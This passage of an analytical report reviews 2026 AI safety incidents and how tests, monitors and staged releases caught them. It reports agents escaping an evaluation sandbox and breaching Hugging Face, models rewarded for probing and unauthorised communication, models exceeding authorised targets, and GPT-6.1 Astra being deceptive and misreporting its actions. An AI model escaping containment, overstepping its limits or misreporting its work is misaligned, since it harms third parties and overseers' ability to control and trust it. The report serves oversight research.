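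| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, which had begun on 11 July | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began to stop the evaluation and found the connection the next day |

The decision to stop came about seven weeks after the first observation and eight days after the break-in. The victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew about its part in it.

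OpenAI also found earlier signs when it reviewed the training records. During a training run that contributed to the research model, models had increasingly probed their surroundings and communicated without permission. According to Axios, training had sometimes rewarded them for succeeding this way.

### Replaying the breach with better monitors

OpenAI said in August that the monitoring it had by then would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October, it reported that when it replayed the recorded activity, its new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

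Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, points out that this was OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also already knew what had happened, and during its investigation it used that knowledge to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. The replay therefore resembles the simulation that found calculator hacking in a model OpenAI had already released. Both show that a method could have caught a known problem, which is easier than catching an unknown one.

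An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, but let the evaluation continue.

A real incident on 20 September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, as Business Today also reports. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI had announced in August that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The monitors worked quickly, but if that rule applied here, staff took longer than it allowed. Still, stopping the run took hours, compared with weeks in the earlier case.

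After the breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened the isolation of its test environments. It now requires monitoring of all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. It also now requires a model to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation before staff can use it, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

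One new test, based on the breach, gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol in simulations to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the target relies on.

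The two results are compatible because the situations differ. But they suggest that a test built from one incident may be better at measuring how likely a model is to repeat that incident than how likely it is to exceed limits in general. The same could be true of the tests OpenAI built from its long-running model's failures.

OpenAI also reran ExploitGym tasks with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT normally uses, and found that this setup can make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. Testing the model without that setup would therefore have greatly overstated the danger to ChatGPT's customers. But the model was running without it when it attacked Hugging Face, so a developer needs to test every setting in which it runs a model, including its own evaluations.

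### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled because of the results of tests before release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal about the results on 28 September. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

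Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper's report did not name the evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, so we don't know whether the tests built from that summer's incidents helped to stop the release.

Customers never used the model, so there were no signals from them. They might well have liked it, since Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Customers would have had little chance of noticing unauthorised steps that the model did not report. An A/B test based on satisfaction could easily have favoured this model, as one had favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o.

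Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain describing a trade-off in safety work. Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The company planned to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse and to keep refining it. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after holding back 6.1.

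This is the clearest of the four cases in which testing protected users. But when a test stops a release, there is no production traffic to compare with the model's scores, which would be the best evidence of how well the test predicts safety in deployment. So nobody can check how accurate these tests were, and GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused many incidents or very few.

### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

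Since tests will miss some failures, a developer can release a model in stages. It gives access to a small group, monitors what happens and lets more people in only if nothing serious turns up. It also keeps the previous version ready so that it can roll back the change. The number of failures that occur before it does so is roughly:

failures = conversations per day × failure rate × (days to notice + days to decide + days to undo)

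Most of the delay with GPT-4o came from noticing the problem and restoring the old version, so better detection would have helped. With the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff saw signs early, and most of the delay came from deciding to stop. Clearer rules about who must act on a warning would have helped most there.

Releasing a system to fewer users first reduces the harm from failures but also makes them harder to find. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and fails in one of every 100,000. Over three days, a full release would produce about 300 failures, and a release to 1% of users would produce about three. If staff read a random tenth of the conversations from the smaller release, they would have only about a 26% chance of seeing even one failure. Automated monitors can scan every conversation, but the developer has to know what they should look for.

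Releasing a model to a small group of users first helps only if the developer measures the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was in effect such a release, and the update passed because the company measured users' approval. The limited release of the long-running model worked better because staff and monitors looked at the model's actions. Monitoring actions also exposed the espionage group GTG-1002.

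Rollback can restore an old model, but it can't recall a method published on GitHub, data copied from another company or an angry message a user has already sent. Withdrawing a model also becomes harder once people are attached to it, as the protests over GPT-4o's removal showed.

OpenAI concluded from the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers must combine tests with monitoring and the ability to pause. thezvi accepts that this can work if developers use the warnings to find and fix the underlying problem, but says they are "sitting on a time bomb" if they only patch each new symptom.

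### Failures that never become case reports

Four cases can't show how often each kind of signal works, because developers choose which failures to describe. There is usually little to report when a routine test catches a fault and the developer fixes it before release, but a public incident forces the company to explain itself.

Suppose tests stop 90 of 100 dangerous versions and the other ten cause incidents. If the developer publishes accounts of one of the 90 and three of the ten, readers will see three failures of testing for every success. Cases like GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore be much more common than the public record suggests, or they may really be rare.

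Developers also have reasons not to report incidents that nobody else has noticed. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, praised OpenAI for its account of the long-running model and mentioned the "many counter-incentives" to publishing such things. Failures that no test, monitor or user detected are missing from case reports too, which makes every method look better than it is.

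Hindsight can also make a warning look more reliable than it was. Some testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but OpenAI has not said how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about four updates in five, their doubts in April 2025 were only weak evidence of a problem. The alert of 27 June is hard to judge for the same reason, since a security team may receive many alerts that lead to nothing.

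In most of these cases OpenAI also investigated itself. The Hugging Face breach is a partial exception, because METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour independently.

Developers could supply the missing numbers by recording, for every version they considered releasing, the test results, any staff concerns, the release decision, and the incidents found in the following months. Outsiders could then count correct warnings, false alarms and misses for each kind of signal. A deployment simulation could at least estimate how unreleased versions would have behaved.

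| Case | Test results | Users' signals | What caught the problem | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good, but no test measured sycophancy and some expert testers had doubts | Approval in the A/B test, then public complaints | Complaints and monitoring of early use | About three days to the first fix and five to full withdrawal | Tests for sycophancy, and behaviour problems can block a release |
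| Long-running model, 2026 | Existing tests missed the failures | None published | Monitored internal use | Not published | Tests built from the incidents, and monitoring of whole sequences of actions |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | The evaluation measured ability, and checks of the containment had missed flaws | None, because the main model had no customers | Staff saw early signs, but only the alert of 19 July led OpenAI to stop | About seven weeks from the first observation and eight days from the break-in | Monitoring of evaluations, stricter isolation and rules for pausing |
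| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations | None, because OpenAI never released it | Internal tests | Before any public use | OpenAI cancelled the release and issued GPT-6.2 in November |
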